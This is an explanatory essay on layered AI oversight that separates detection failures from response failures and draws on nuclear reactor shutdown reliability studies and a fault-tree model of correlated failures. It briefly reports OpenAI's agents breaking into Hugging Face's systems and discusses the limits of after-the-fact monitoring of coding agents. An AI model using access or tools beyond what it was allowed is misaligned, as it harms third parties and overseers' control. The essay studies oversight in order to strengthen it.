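# Detection failures and response failures in layered AI oversight

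## What is the difference between failing to notice a danger and failing to act on it?

Several kinds of organisation watch over the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build, sell and use in their own work. The companies employ safety staff, and outside groups and government institutes test the models. Regulators enforce what laws exist, and journalists or firms harmed by an AI system sometimes find problems that everyone else missed. The hope is that if one of them misses a dangerous system, another will catch it, but this won't work if they all fail at once.

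Layered oversight can fail in two ways. Either none of the overseers notices the danger, or some notice and none does enough about it in time. Nuclear engineers make a similar distinction when they study reactor shutdown systems, analysing failures to measure the trouble separately from failures to carry out the shutdown. The distinction is harder to make when several organisations are involved, because one organisation's failure to act is often the reason another fails to notice.

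A *layer* is one body or group that could notice an AI hazard, act on it, or both. A layer has a *detection failure* when it does not realize in time that a hazard exists. It has a *response failure* when it does realize this but still takes no adequate action in time. A *joint failure* happens when every layer fails on the same hazard, in either way. Joint failures can be mixed, as when two layers miss a hazard and a third knows about it but does not act.

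### Who can see and who can act

The layers differ a good deal in what they can see and what they can do.

- A developer's safety team sees the most. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, which Tarre (2026) described in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, analyses the agents' reasoning and tool use and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. The company can also switch a model off.
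- Outside evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, see what a developer agrees to show them. They can advise the developer and publish what they find.
- Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test models, but companies can decline to give them early access. When that happens, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public.
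- Regulators see what the law lets them demand. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can request information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and ask for a model's withdrawal.
- Affected third parties see the damage on their own premises. They can defend themselves and complain. In the EU, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report on the Commission's new powers, any person or company can file a complaint with the AI Office.
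- The press and the public see what others publish or leak. They can order nothing, though publicity makes inaction more expensive.

Bodies that can notice a danger from AI rarely have the power to act on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reviews the laws, guidelines and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Only four of the 31 bodies that these governments created specifically for AI have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan office that so far exists only in a bill. Almost every body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on what it finds. The rules are also weak on detection. Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 56% don't specify who would detect a breach, and most of those that name a method rely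 on the regulated party to monitor itself.

### Why several layers can be worth little more than one

Using many layers of protection is called defence in depth. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Defense in depth* describes "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense", so that safety never depends on a single layer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends the same approach for general-purpose AI, and compares it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing against an infection.

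*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails one time in a hundred with a stack of weaker ones that each fail one time in ten. Ten of the weaker techniques would all fail together once in ten billion cases, but only if their failures are independent, meaning that one technique's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

Suppose two water pumps each break down because of an internal fault one time in ten when needed. If these faults are independent, both pumps fail together one time in a hundred. If both pumps also share a power supply that fails one time in twenty, the chance of having no water rises to about six in a hundred, because a power failure stops both. A third pump on the same supply lowers the chance only to about five in a hundred, and adding more pumps cannot bring it below that.

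Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several redundant parts fail within the same period because of one shared cause. The University of Idaho textbook chapter *Common cause failures* lists vibration, contamination, miscalibration and poor maintenance as typical causes, and warns that a reliability model that leaves them out may badly underestimate the risk. The parts' *coupling* is whatever they share that lets one cause disable them all, which for the pumps is the power supply.

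Layers of AI oversight are often coupled because they rely on the same information. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Their study covered 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as in scope (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI's own report ran from before the attack to the days after it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outside that week, readers had no second account to check against OpenAI's, so for part of the incident both layers in effect depended on OpenAI.

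### From a signal to an action

To say where a layer failed, one has to break its job into steps. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a study of how ready the US government was for AI emergencies, worked with two: detect and respond. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, finds four in the work on AI systems that escape human control, namely detection, verification, response and recovery. Recovery matters less here, since the question is whether anything stops the hazard in the first place. But neither scheme makes a separate step of telling somebody else, and when the work is spread over six kinds of organisation that step carries a lot of weight. Five steps serve better:

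1. Sense: some trace of the hazard reaches the layer, such as a log entry, a strange test result or an intrusion alert.
2. Interpret: somebody there understands what the trace means.
3. Pass on: that person tells whoever else needs to know.
4. Decide: somebody with the standing to do so settles on a measure.
5. Act: the layer carries the measure out, and it works.

A layer has a detection failure when it fails to sense a danger or to interpret what it sensed. A company may have a perfect record of everything its agents did and still have a detection failure, if nobody read the record or nobody understood it. A layer has a response failure when it detects the danger but fails to decide what to do or to act.

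Failing to pass on a warning is hard to classify because it involves two layers. We can classify it by judging each layer separately, according to what its own people understood. A layer that knows of a hazard and does not tell the others has a response failure, because it could have told them. A layer that never heard has a detection failure. Both failures count because two separate defences failed. Silence can also be a common cause of failures across layers. If every other layer depends on the developer for information, one response failure at the developer causes detection failures in all the others.

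Wasil and colleagues wrote a fictional scenario that can be used to try the rule. A company's new model speeds up AI research tenfold, and evaluations show that it has dangerous capabilities. The leadership uses it internally anyway because it fears that a less careful competitor would otherwise get ahead. Some employees are alarmed, but they do not know whom in government to contact, or when anyone would take them seriously. The leadership has a response failure because it knows about the danger and goes ahead. The worried employees, treated as a separate layer, also have one if they stay quiet. Any agency that would have stepped in if they had called has a detection failure. Anyone who looked only at the agency would conclude that the government needed better tests, when it needed to give employees a known contact.

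The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. Gao reports a complaint from Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act (the EU's main AI law), that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. If he is right, the AI Office had a detection failure until the post appeared. OpenAI also had one at first, since according to Fortune it was not aware that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had a response failure only if it delayed telling others after it found out. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after the break-in, so an AI Office that had known in July could have talked to OpenAI but could not yet have fined it or required anything of it. A detection failure can hide a response failure that would have followed, so a tally of past incidents will probably undercount response failures.

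The rule does not settle every case. Suppose a regulator receives a warning and does not believe it. Strictly, it never understood that the hazard existed, so this is a detection failure at the interpreting step. But people find it easier to disbelieve a warning when accepting it would have unwelcome consequences. The best test is probably what the people involved said and wrote at the time. If they described the danger as real, the case is a response failure, even if they later claim that nobody could have known. If no such record survives, the case should be classified as "unclear".

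### Authority, time and will

A layer that has noticed a hazard may still lack any of three things.

An overseer that notices a danger may lack the *authority* to act on it. Outside evaluators and government institutes ordinarily lack this authority, and Schwab and colleagues found the same of most of the purpose-built AI bodies they mapped. Even a strong regulator's authority can depend on how it noticed the danger. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, the Commission can ask a developer to mitigate a systemic risk where a formal evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A well-founded suspicion from another source does not meet that condition, though the same article also lets the Commission ask for a model's restriction or withdrawal where "necessary and appropriate".

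An overseer may notice a danger but lack the *time* to act on it. The monitor that Tarre described in March 2026 reviewed sessions after they had ended, so any harm an agent did within a session had already happened when the review began. Gruetzemacher points out that some losses of control could happen faster than humans can make decisions, and for accidental ones proposes circuit breakers, which are automatic shutdowns set up in advance, like those that halt trading when the stock market falls. With a circuit breaker, people make the decision at a calmer moment and nobody has to interpret anything during the emergency, so it is a partial exception to the five steps.

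An organization may also lack *will*, the readiness to accept the losses that acting brings. The leadership in the scenario by Wasil and colleagues has all the authority and time it needs. Real companies do sometimes accept such losses. When OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use in July 2026, a staff member who posts as roon remarked that it had done so "at expense to internal acceleration". Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the comment in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, replied that it was bad news for such a step to count as good news. Law can penalize inaction, but mostly it does not yet. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious AI incidents, and 19 of them set no consequence for failing to report.

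These shortages need different remedies. A new statute can supply authority, but it won't help with a hazard that is over in an hour. An automatic breaker won't help if managers are free to disable it.

### What "at once" means

Layers of oversight can fail jointly even if they fail at different times. Each layer has a window that opens when it could first learn of the hazard and closes when it can no longer prevent the harm. For example, an evaluator might miss a flaw in March, the developer's monitor might miss it in June, and a regulator might hear of it in August but not act. If the flaw was present throughout and the harm occurs in September, the three failures count as one joint failure.

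A layer counts as a backup against a hazard only if its window overlaps with the time when the hazard is live and can still be stopped. Groups like METR and Apollo Research test models before release under voluntary arrangements, and evaluators report that they get days rather than weeks to do it. These tests may help a lot against flaws that users would otherwise encounter, but they can't protect against a model that does its damage inside the company a month before the evaluators arrive. A company with six layers of oversight may therefore have only two or three that protect against any particular danger.

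### What turns on the answer

An oversight layer's chance of stopping a hazard is the chance that it detects the hazard times the chance that it then acts. A layer that detects 90% of hazards but acts on only 20% of those stops 18% of all hazards. Perfect tests would raise that to 20%, while doubling the share it acts on would raise it to 36%. If the layer instead detected 20% of hazards and acted on 90% of those, emergency powers and shutdown drills would help very little, and better tests would help much more.

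Much current effort goes into detection. When the governments that Schwab and colleagues studied deal with AI models directly, they tend to build the capacity to observe the models without imposing duties on the companies that make them. Gruetzemacher complains that research on loss of control focuses almost entirely on prevention, with very little on what to do once an AI system is out of control. This doesn't prove that response is weaker than detection, since people may be spending on detection because it is so poor. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found particularly clear gaps in both emergency response and incident reporting. Fewer than 30% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

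## What did nuclear engineers find when they separated sensing from actuation?

Engineers have counted how often sensing and actuation each fail in the layered automatic systems that shut down nuclear reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned a series of reliability studies of these systems, NUREG/CR-5500, which cover the reactors of four manufacturers and draw on failure records from 1984 to 1998. The studies divide each system into stages and estimate how much of the risk comes from each. Whether sensing or actuation contributed more risk depended heavily on whether a human operator was assumed to step in.

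### From a pressure reading to a falling rod

When conditions in a reactor become unsafe, the protection system puts control rods into the core, which stops the nuclear reaction. Engineers call this a trip or a scram. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability Study*, follow the signal through a Westinghouse reactor in four stages:

1. Sensor channels. Instruments measure temperature, pressure and other quantities. A processing module converts each measurement into a signal, and a switch called a bistable flips if the signal passes a set limit. A typical large plant has four channels.
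2. Logic trains. Two cabinets of electronics each receive the output of all four channels. In each cabinet, a "universal card" checks whether enough channels have flipped (two of four, for high pressure). If so, a "driver card" passes the signal on.
3. Trip breakers. Each driver card opens one of two circuit breakers.
4. Control rods. Opening either breaker cuts the power to the rod drives, and 40 to 60 clusters of rods drop into the core.

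The shutdown system is highly redundant. The reactor fails to shut down only if at least three of the four channels, both trains, both breakers, or enough of the rods fail. The study set the threshold for rods at ten, although earlier analyses had used two or three.

The NRC's *General Electric Reactor Protection System Unavailability, 1984–1995* describes the same sequence in General Electric's reactors, with different hardware. Four channels feed two trip systems, which do the logic. The trip systems cut the current to a pair of small solenoid valves at each of the 120 to 190 rods. Those valves release air, which lets larger valves open, and pressurized water pushes the rod up into the core. The valves and water supply for one rod make up its hydraulic control unit.

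In both designs, the channels do the sensing and the trains or trip systems do the logic. The breakers or valves, together with the rods, do the actuation.

### Counting failures that hardly ever happen

American Westinghouse reactors had 1,845 unplanned shutdowns from 1984 to 1995, and the protection system as a whole never failed. This record gives little information about how small the risk is, since a fairly mediocre system could also get through 1,845 demands (occasions when it has to work) without a failure. Eide and colleagues therefore studied individual parts, where failures do occur.

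They reviewed about 15,000 event records and kept those in which a part had lost, or might have lost, its safety function. They noted whether one part had failed or several had failed from the same cause, and used shutdown histories and test schedules to estimate how often each type of part had to work. They then entered the resulting failure probabilities into a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure of the protection system back to the combinations of part failures that would cause it. The other studies used the same method on about 7,000 events for General Electric, 2,400 for Combustion Engineering and 600 for Babcock & Wilcox.

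All four studies found that parts rarely fail together by coincidence. Common-cause failures make up about 95% of the Westinghouse system's failure probability, about 99% of Combustion Engineering's and more than 99% of Babcock & Wilcox's. In the General Electric system, combinations of independent failures contribute less than 0.1%.

Each of the two Westinghouse driver cards fails about 3.4 times in 10,000 demands. If they failed independently, both would fail together about once in nine million demands. The study's estimate for both failing from a shared cause is once in 100,000 demands, nearly ninety times as often, even though shared causes account for only about 3% of a card's failure probability. Engineers call this share the beta factor.

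According to the NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, about 80% of common-cause events across all four manufacturers came from normal wear or from parts that had drifted out of specification. Design and manufacturing faults caused 7%, and human error 6%. Most of the parts involved were degraded but had not completely failed. At Combustion Engineering plants, staff found nearly all failures through tests or on their rounds, and only two were discovered when a reactor needed to trip.

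These percentages are less certain than they look. Eide and colleagues count a combination of failures as common-cause if it includes even one common-cause event, which raises the share a little. The data are also sparse for the driver cards, the largest single contributor to the Westinghouse total. The only known case of both cards failing together happened in 1989, during maintenance while the plant was shut down, and the engineers left it out of the main calculation. Their estimate for the cards therefore relies on the general pattern of shared failures in other parts. The estimate for the whole Westinghouse system ranges from about 6 to 57 failures per million demands, so the broad conclusion about common causes is much more reliable than any single figure.

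### What the manual switch changes

Control rooms have a switch for shutting the reactor down by hand. The engineers calculated each system's failure probability twice, first assuming the operator would never use the switch, then assuming the operator usually would. The table gives failures per million demands. The General Electric figures are calculated from the percentages in the NRC's *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*.

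| Stage | General Electric, automatic only | General Electric, with manual switch | Westinghouse, automatic only | Westinghouse, with manual switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor channels | 3.4 | 0.13 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Logic | 0.35 | 0.36 | 13 | 0.13 |
| Valves or breakers | 1.86 | 1.85 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Rods | 0.23 | 0.26 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Whole system | 5.8 | 2.6 | 22 | 5.5 |

(The Westinghouse stages add up to slightly less than the study's total for the automatic system.)

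Without the operator, the General Electric system fails 5.8 times per million demands. The channels account for 58% of that and the hydraulic control units for 32%, so sensing looks weaker than actuation. With the operator, the system fails 2.6 times per million demands. The channels account for 5% of that and the hydraulic control units for 71%, so actuation looks much weaker than sensing.

The actuation part barely changed, from 1.86 (32% of 5.8) to 1.85 (71% of 2.6), while the sensing part fell about 96%, from 3.4 to 0.13. An operator who sees trouble on other gauges can make up for failed sensors, but pressing a switch does nothing for a valve that won't open. Logic failures didn't decrease either, because the manual signal in this design still has to pass through the trip system's relays.

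The solenoid valves had a history of shared faults. In 1984 all of one plant's valves had the wrong seating material, and two similar but smaller cases followed in 1994. Liquid thread sealant caused other common-cause failures. The NRC credits a rule requiring plants to test 10% of their rods every four months with catching such problems before they became complete failures.

In the Westinghouse result, the logic between sensing and actuation causes 63% of the automatic system's failures, and the two driver cards alone cause 46.1%. Four separate channels feed the system, but all their signals have to pass through one of two cards of the same design. Comparing only sensing with actuation would have missed the largest risk.

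AI oversight also has a middle stage, which covers passing a warning on and deciding what to do about it. Several evaluators may warn about the same model, but if all their warnings go to the same few managers, or to one government office, those people are in the same position as the driver cards.

The manual switch nearly eliminates the Westinghouse logic failures, from 13 per million to 0.13, because its signal bypasses the driver cards. It only halves the channel failures, because Eide and colleagues assumed that an operator missing most of the trip signals in the control room would fail to act half the time, compared with 1% of the time for an operator who could see them. With the switch, channels cause 47% of the remaining failures, and breakers and rods together cause 51%.

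The engineers chose those operator figures rather than measuring them, and the General Electric reversal depends on the 1% figure. If the operators there also failed half the time when the channels had failed, the channels would still cause roughly 40% of failures, nearly as many as the hydraulic control units at about 45%. So the data establish at most that a bypass reduces failures upstream of the point where it joins and does not affect those downstream. The size of the reduction depends on how well people notice trouble without the instruments meant to show it.

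The other two manufacturers fit this pattern. Combustion Engineering's four designs fail between 6.5 and 7.5 times per million demands without the operator, mostly because of trip relays and the mechanical parts of breakers. The NRC found that manual shutdown lowers this failure rate by 13% in a design with no trip breakers and by 78% in one with four.

The NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary* has the sharpest contrast: manual shutdown removes 99% of the failure probability in the design used at the Oconee plant, but 48% at Davis-Besse, a plant by the same manufacturer. Both plants have trip breakers and a separate electronic trip. At Oconee each drops a different group of rods, while at Davis-Besse each drops all of them. A fault in the rods therefore matters a great deal at Davis-Besse, and manual shutdown cannot overcome it.

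For AI oversight, this means that whether detection or response is the weaker half depends on what would happen if the usual route failed. A way to stop a dangerous system without relying on the usual overseers to notice it would make detection failures less important, but it would not fix an "off" switch that doesn't work.

### Salem, February 1983

The studies start in 1984, the year after the most serious failure of this kind in the United States. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, an article from the NRC's office for operating data, describes it as the first time an American commercial reactor failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal. The reactor, Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey, failed this way twice in four days, and at first nobody noticed.

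On 22 February 1983 the reactor was running at low power when it lost a pump that supplied water to its steam generators. An electrical transfer had also failed and set off many alarms, and the crew took 20 to 30 seconds to work out what was happening. According to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983), the supervisor then ordered a manual trip, and the operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back. At almost the same moment the automatic system sent its own trip signal, but neither breaker opened in response. The manual trip shut down the reactor, so the crew had no reason to suspect that the automatic trip had failed.

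The company restarted the reactor on 23 February and ran it for three more days without a working automatic shutdown system. On 25 February the water level in a steam generator fell and triggered the automatic shutdown signal, but both breakers again stayed closed. This time the operators shut the reactor down by hand about 24 seconds later, in response to the state of the plant. They did not realize that the automatic system had failed until about 30 minutes after that.

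Lights on the panel showed that the system had demanded a trip, but the operators "neither understood nor trusted" them. They had some reason for distrust, since tests in March found that a signal lasting less than a hundredth of a second could light the panel without tripping the reactor. The company went back to the computer printout from 22 February only after an NRC team arrived on 26 February and began asking questions. It then found that the same failure had happened on the 22nd.

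The cause was a small attachment that is supposed to open each breaker when the attachment's coil loses power. The attachments were worn, dirty and badly lubricated, and the plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. Breakers at Salem's second reactor had already failed in August 1982 and January 1983, and the NRC's *Issue 75* notes that two earlier bulletins and a circular to plant owners had described closely related problems. After the January failure, technicians cleaned and lubricated the attachments at Unit 1, but the work order wrongly classed the job as unrelated to safety, so the quality assurance staff never reviewed it.

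The machine failure at Salem was clearly in actuation, since the sensors and logic worked. Manual shutdown succeeded because the switch also operated a second coil on the same breakers. The automatic signal did not reach that coil at the time.

The people who ran the reactor, however, had a detection failure at the interpreting step. The hazard was that the reactor had no working automatic shutdown, and the company did not know this from 22 February until after the second failure on 25 February, even though the evidence was in its own printout. The manual switch had hidden the actuation failure, so nobody looked for it, and the plant had no formal procedure for reviewing a trip afterwards.

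The same could easily happen with AI. If one overseer stops a dangerous system, the others may never find out that their own safeguards would have failed.

In a letter to Senator Joseph Biden that June, the NRC (1983) said it had proposed a fine of $850,000. It also said the events at Salem would roughly double the NRC staff's estimate of how often reactors fail to shut down, which had been 3 in 100,000 demands. The NRC required Westinghouse plants to connect the automatic signal to the second coil, and required all plants to review every unplanned shutdown before restarting. These changes seem to have worked. In most earlier risk estimates, the breakers were the main weakness of Westinghouse systems, but in the data from 1984 to 1995 they caused less than 10% of failures when operator action is not counted.

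### Where does the sensor end?

Concern about such failures predated Salem. In 1969 an advisory committee warned regulators that common causes might make shutdown systems less reliable than expected from their redundancy. In 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods at a Browns Ferry reactor failed to go in fully. After Salem, the NRC finished a rule it had been working on for years, which took effect in 1984.

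The rule is now in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*. An anticipated transient without scram is an expected kind of disturbance followed by a failure to shut down. The rule requires backup equipment that is independent of the normal trip system and "diverse" from it. Boiling-water reactors, such as General Electric's, must have a second way to insert the rods that is diverse "from sensor output to the final actuation device". Westinghouse plants must have diverse equipment that starts the emergency water supply and stops the turbine, but the rule does not require a second way to insert the rods.

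The rule exempts sensors, so both systems may share them. The task force behind the rule reasoned that a reactor's sensors measure many different things, and that staff check the readings so often that they would probably find a shared fault. How much equipment the systems may share therefore depends on where the sensor is considered to end.

In many boiling-water reactors, a transmitter turns the pressure or water level into an electrical signal and sends it by wire to a circuit board called a trip unit. Like the Westinghouse bistable, the trip unit flips when the signal passes a set limit. Most of these reactors had trip units from a single manufacturer, often Rosemount, in both the normal system and the backup. The BWR Owners' Group, which represented the utilities that ran the reactors, argued in its *Appeal From Staff Decision Requiring Total Equipment Diversity Under ATWS Rule* (1989)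 that the trip unit was part of the sensor and so exempt. Older instruments had the two in one housing, and the owners said that separating them with a wire did not make them any more likely to fail together.

As a fallback, the owners argued that the systems were already diverse. The trip unit in the normal system signals a trip by switching off and the one in the backup by switching on, so a fault that forced both units into the same state would trip the reactor through one system or the other. The owners also argued that new trip units would cost about $170,000 per plant and, by their calculation, bring at most $60,000 of benefit, and that technicians would make more mistakes with two kinds of equipment than with one. An NRC advisory committee had some sympathy with them, and wrote that "reliability is the objective, and not diversity per se".

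The NRC's staff recommended rejecting the appeal, though it conceded that the task force's report was ambiguous about where the sensor ended. Miraglia (1990), in *Request for CRGR Review of the BWROG Appeal of the Staff Position*, passed on the staff's finding that industry standards and General Electric's own documents treat the sensor and the trip unit as separate components. The staff also pointed out that parts of the trip unit other than the switch could fail, and that Rosemount had recently reported a faulty component that might stop a unit from working in either state. Every automatic channel that could shut down a reactor after it lost its water supply used identical trip units.

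The staff's argument about risk was stronger, because the rule existed to stop one fault from disabling both systems, and identical trip units made that possible. But the owners were right that the wire made no difference. If identical trip units are dangerous on a separate board, they are also dangerous inside the sensor's housing, where the owners understood the staff to accept them.

The boundary between sensing and logic also affects the statistics. The reliability studies count bistables as part of the sensor channel, where the owners wanted to put the trip unit. The staff's definition of a sensor would exclude both the bistables and the modules that process the signal. In the Westinghouse study, bistables cause 11.5% of failures when the operator is not counted, and processing modules cause another 7.8%. Moving both from sensing to logic would cut sensing's share of failures from 24%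 to under 5%. With the manual switch included, it would fall from 47% to almost nothing.

The instruments contribute little to the modeled failures because they are so varied. The model includes no common cause that disables the temperature and pressure instruments together. But the bistables that receive their signals are alike, and a shared cause can disable them all.

In AI oversight, the disputed boundary between detection and response is at the interpreting step. Counting a hazard as detected once a warning arrives, whether or not the overseer understands it, reclassifies many detection failures as response failures and could lead to the opposite conclusion from the same incidents. Figures from different sources are comparable only if the sources put the boundary in the same place.

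### Where the comparison with institutions is weak

The reactor studies can give percentages because plants test reactor parts often. Staff at Westinghouse plants check the sensor channels every 12 hours and test them more thoroughly every three months. They test each logic train and breaker every two months, and move every rod slightly each month. This gave Eide and colleagues data on more than 13,000 occasions when a trip breaker had to open and over 7,000 when a driver card had to work. Regular testing also finds wear before it has disabled every copy of a part. Nobody tests an AI regulator's emergency powers every two months, and most AI oversight bodies are too new to have much of a record.

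AI companies and governments can also lose money by acting, argue that a warning is exaggerated, or wait to see whether others act first. Their failures to act may therefore have shared causes that no reactor part has. Reactor owners are a closer comparison. Salem's owner ran a plant with badly maintained breakers, and owners of boiling-water reactors spent more than a year contesting a part that cost them $170,000 a plant.

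Many reactor faults are harmless by design. In General Electric's system, a sensor that loses power produces a trip signal, and a Westinghouse breaker is built to open if its coil loses power. Such faults cause unnecessary shutdowns, and the studies leave them out. In AI oversight, the company usually carries on if an evaluator runs out of time or a regulator hears nothing. Faults that would be harmless in a reactor can therefore be dangerous in AI oversight, so the reactor figures are a poor guide to how often AI oversight fails.

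Engineers also decide in advance what counts as danger. A reactor shuts down automatically when the pressure passes a set limit, and nobody has to decide at that moment whether the limit was sensible. With AI, people often have to argue about whether a test result is alarming when the system is already in use.

The operators are the only people in the fault trees, and their failure rates of 1% and 50% are assumptions. In a fault tree for AI oversight, almost all the failure rates would be assumptions like these.

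## What does it mean to say that one half is more correlated?

People who say that overseers' failures to act are "more correlated" than their failures to notice, or the reverse, may be making either of two claims. A fault tree can help clarify what they mean, but if its failure rates are assumed, it can't predict how often AI oversight will fail.

The claim that one half, detection or response, is more correlated can mean two things. It can mean that if one layer has failed in this way, the others probably have too, or that this kind of failure accounts for more of the joint failures. Suppose four overseers rely on the same test report and hardly ever miss a hazard, but all miss it when the report is wrong. Their misses coincide almost perfectly. Now suppose the same four often know of a hazard and leave it alone, each for different reasons. Their failures to act coincide much less, but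 may still let through more hazards because there are so many of them.

The claims matter for different decisions. If overseers miss the same problems, hiring another of the same kind won't help much. How much each half contributes matters to a government that can afford to repair only one and must choose which.

### The beta factor

The *beta factor* is the fraction of a part's failure probability that comes from causes shared by every redundant copy. Marvin Rausand's lecture slides on common cause failures also describe it as the chance that a part's failure is a shared one. If a valve fails once in 100 demands and its beta factor is 10%, a shared cause disables all the redundant valves once in 1,000 demands.

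Even a small share of common failures makes a joint failure much more likely. In the earlier example, ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent (a beta factor of zero), all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated (a beta factor of one), all ten fail together one time in ten, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* points out. A beta factor of 10% gives a joint failure about once in 100 cases, and a beta factor of only 1% gives one about once in 1,000, which is ten million times the rate for independent failures.

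Engineers get beta factors from failure records, expert judgment or checklists. IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions about matters such as physical separation, differences in design and staff training. According to Rausand's slides, the resulting beta factor is between 0.5% and 5% for logic, and between 1% and 10% for both sensors and the devices that carry out the shutdown. The standard therefore includes no assumption that either sensors or shutdown devices are more strongly coupled.

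Nobody has a checklist like that for AI overseers. The beta factors below are invented. They are higher than those for hardware, on the guess that organisations with the same sources and commercial pressures have more in common than two valves do.

### Four overseers

Suppose there are *n* layers. Each misses a given hazard with probability qD and fails to act on a known hazard with probability qR. The beta factors for detection and response are βD and βR. The probability that a layer misses the hazard independently of the other layers is then u = (1 − βD)qD, and the probability that it independently fails to act on a known hazard is v = (1 − βR)qR.

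Assume also that the layers share warnings, so that once one of them notices, all of them know. They stop the hazard if four things are true: no shared cause blinds all the layers, at least one layer avoids a miss of its own, no shared cause keeps all of them from acting, and at least one avoids a failure of its own to act. Multiplying the four probabilities and subtracting from one gives

P(joint failure) = 1 − (1 − βD·qD)(1 − βR·qR)(1 − uⁿ)(1 − vⁿ)

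Suppose there are four layers, with qD = 0.3, βD = 0.2, qR = 0.5 and βR = 0.4. A shared cause makes every layer miss the problem 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3), and u is 0.24, so all four miss it independently only 0.3% of the time. A shared cause stops every layer from acting 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), and v is 0.3, so all four fail to act independently 0.8% of the time. The formula gives the chance that at least one of these failures occurs as 1 − 0.94 × 0.80 × 0.9967 × 0.9919, or 25.7%.

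The formula is approximate because a shared cause and a private one can strike the same layer at once, which makes the layer's true failure rate slightly lower than q. The difference is negligible for reactor parts, which seldom fail, but it is larger here. A layer misses 28.6% of hazards rather than the 30% given by qD, and fails to act on 44% rather than the 50% given by qR.

The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time. Its rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

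| Case | Nobody notices | Somebody notices, nobody acts | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting inputs | 6.3% | 19.3% | 25.7% |
| Layers don't share warnings | 6.3% | 22.1% | 28.4% |
| Fifth layer | 6.1% | 19.0% | 25.0% |
| βD halved | 3.5% | 19.9% | 23.4% |
| βR halved | 6.3% | 11.5% | 17.8% |
| Inputs of the two halves swapped | 20.6% | 5.0% | 25.7% |
| Swapped, βD halved | 12.3% | 5.5% | 17.8% |
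| Swapped, βR halved | 20.6% | 2.8% | 23.4% |

Adding a fifth layer barely reduces joint failures. Even an unlimited number of layers would leave them at 24.8%, because extra layers reduce only the private failures, which four layers have already nearly eliminated. Sharing warnings helps more than a fifth layer because it gives a body that missed the hazard a chance to act on it. Halving the shared cause of inaction helps most, cutting the total by nearly eight percentage points.

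The halving runs slightly understate the benefit of removing a shared cause. Lowering the beta factor while keeping the total failure rate fixed raises private failures, an oddity noted in Rausand's slides. Halving βR in the table cuts the shared part from 20% to 10% but raises v from 0.3 to 0.4. If a reform removed half the shared cause and left private failures unchanged, joint failures would fall to 16.4% instead of 17.8%.

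Swapping the inputs reverses the advice. The total stays at 25.7% because the formula treats the halves alike, but most joint failures are now misses, and halving βD now lowers the total to 17.8%. The arithmetic alone therefore gives no reason to think that either half of AI oversight is weaker. The answer depends on the inputs, much as the weak point of the General Electric reactors moved from sensors to valves once engineers included the operator in their analysis.

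The formula undercounts response failures because a missed detection hides any failure to act that would have followed. A tally of past incidents undercounts them for the same reason. With the original inputs, detection is the better half and accounts for 6.3 points of joint failure. After the swap, response is the better half and has the inputs detection had, but it accounts for only 5.0 points.

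### When the more correlated half does less harm

The next example also has four layers. Misses are rare but have a very high beta factor (qD = 0.05, βD = 0.9), while failures to act are common and mostly private (qR = 0.5, βR = 0.2).

All four layers miss the same hazard 4.5% of the time, and all four fail to act on a known hazard 12.3% of the time. If one layer has missed a hazard, the chance that the other three have missed it too is about 90%, compared with about 27% for failures to act. Detection failures are therefore more correlated by this measure, even though response failures let more hazards through.

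Joint failures of both kinds total 16.3%, and removing the shared blind spot entirely would lower that only to 12.3%. Joint failures to act can also be as common as joint misses without any shared cause. In this example, each layer fails to act 46% of the time once the overlap between causes is removed. Four independent layers with that failure rate would all fail to act together about 4.5% of the time, as often as the four layers that share a blind spot all miss together.

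The Westinghouse driver cards were a similar case. Their beta factor was only about 3%, but Eide and colleagues found that the cards' shared failures were the automatic system's largest single risk.

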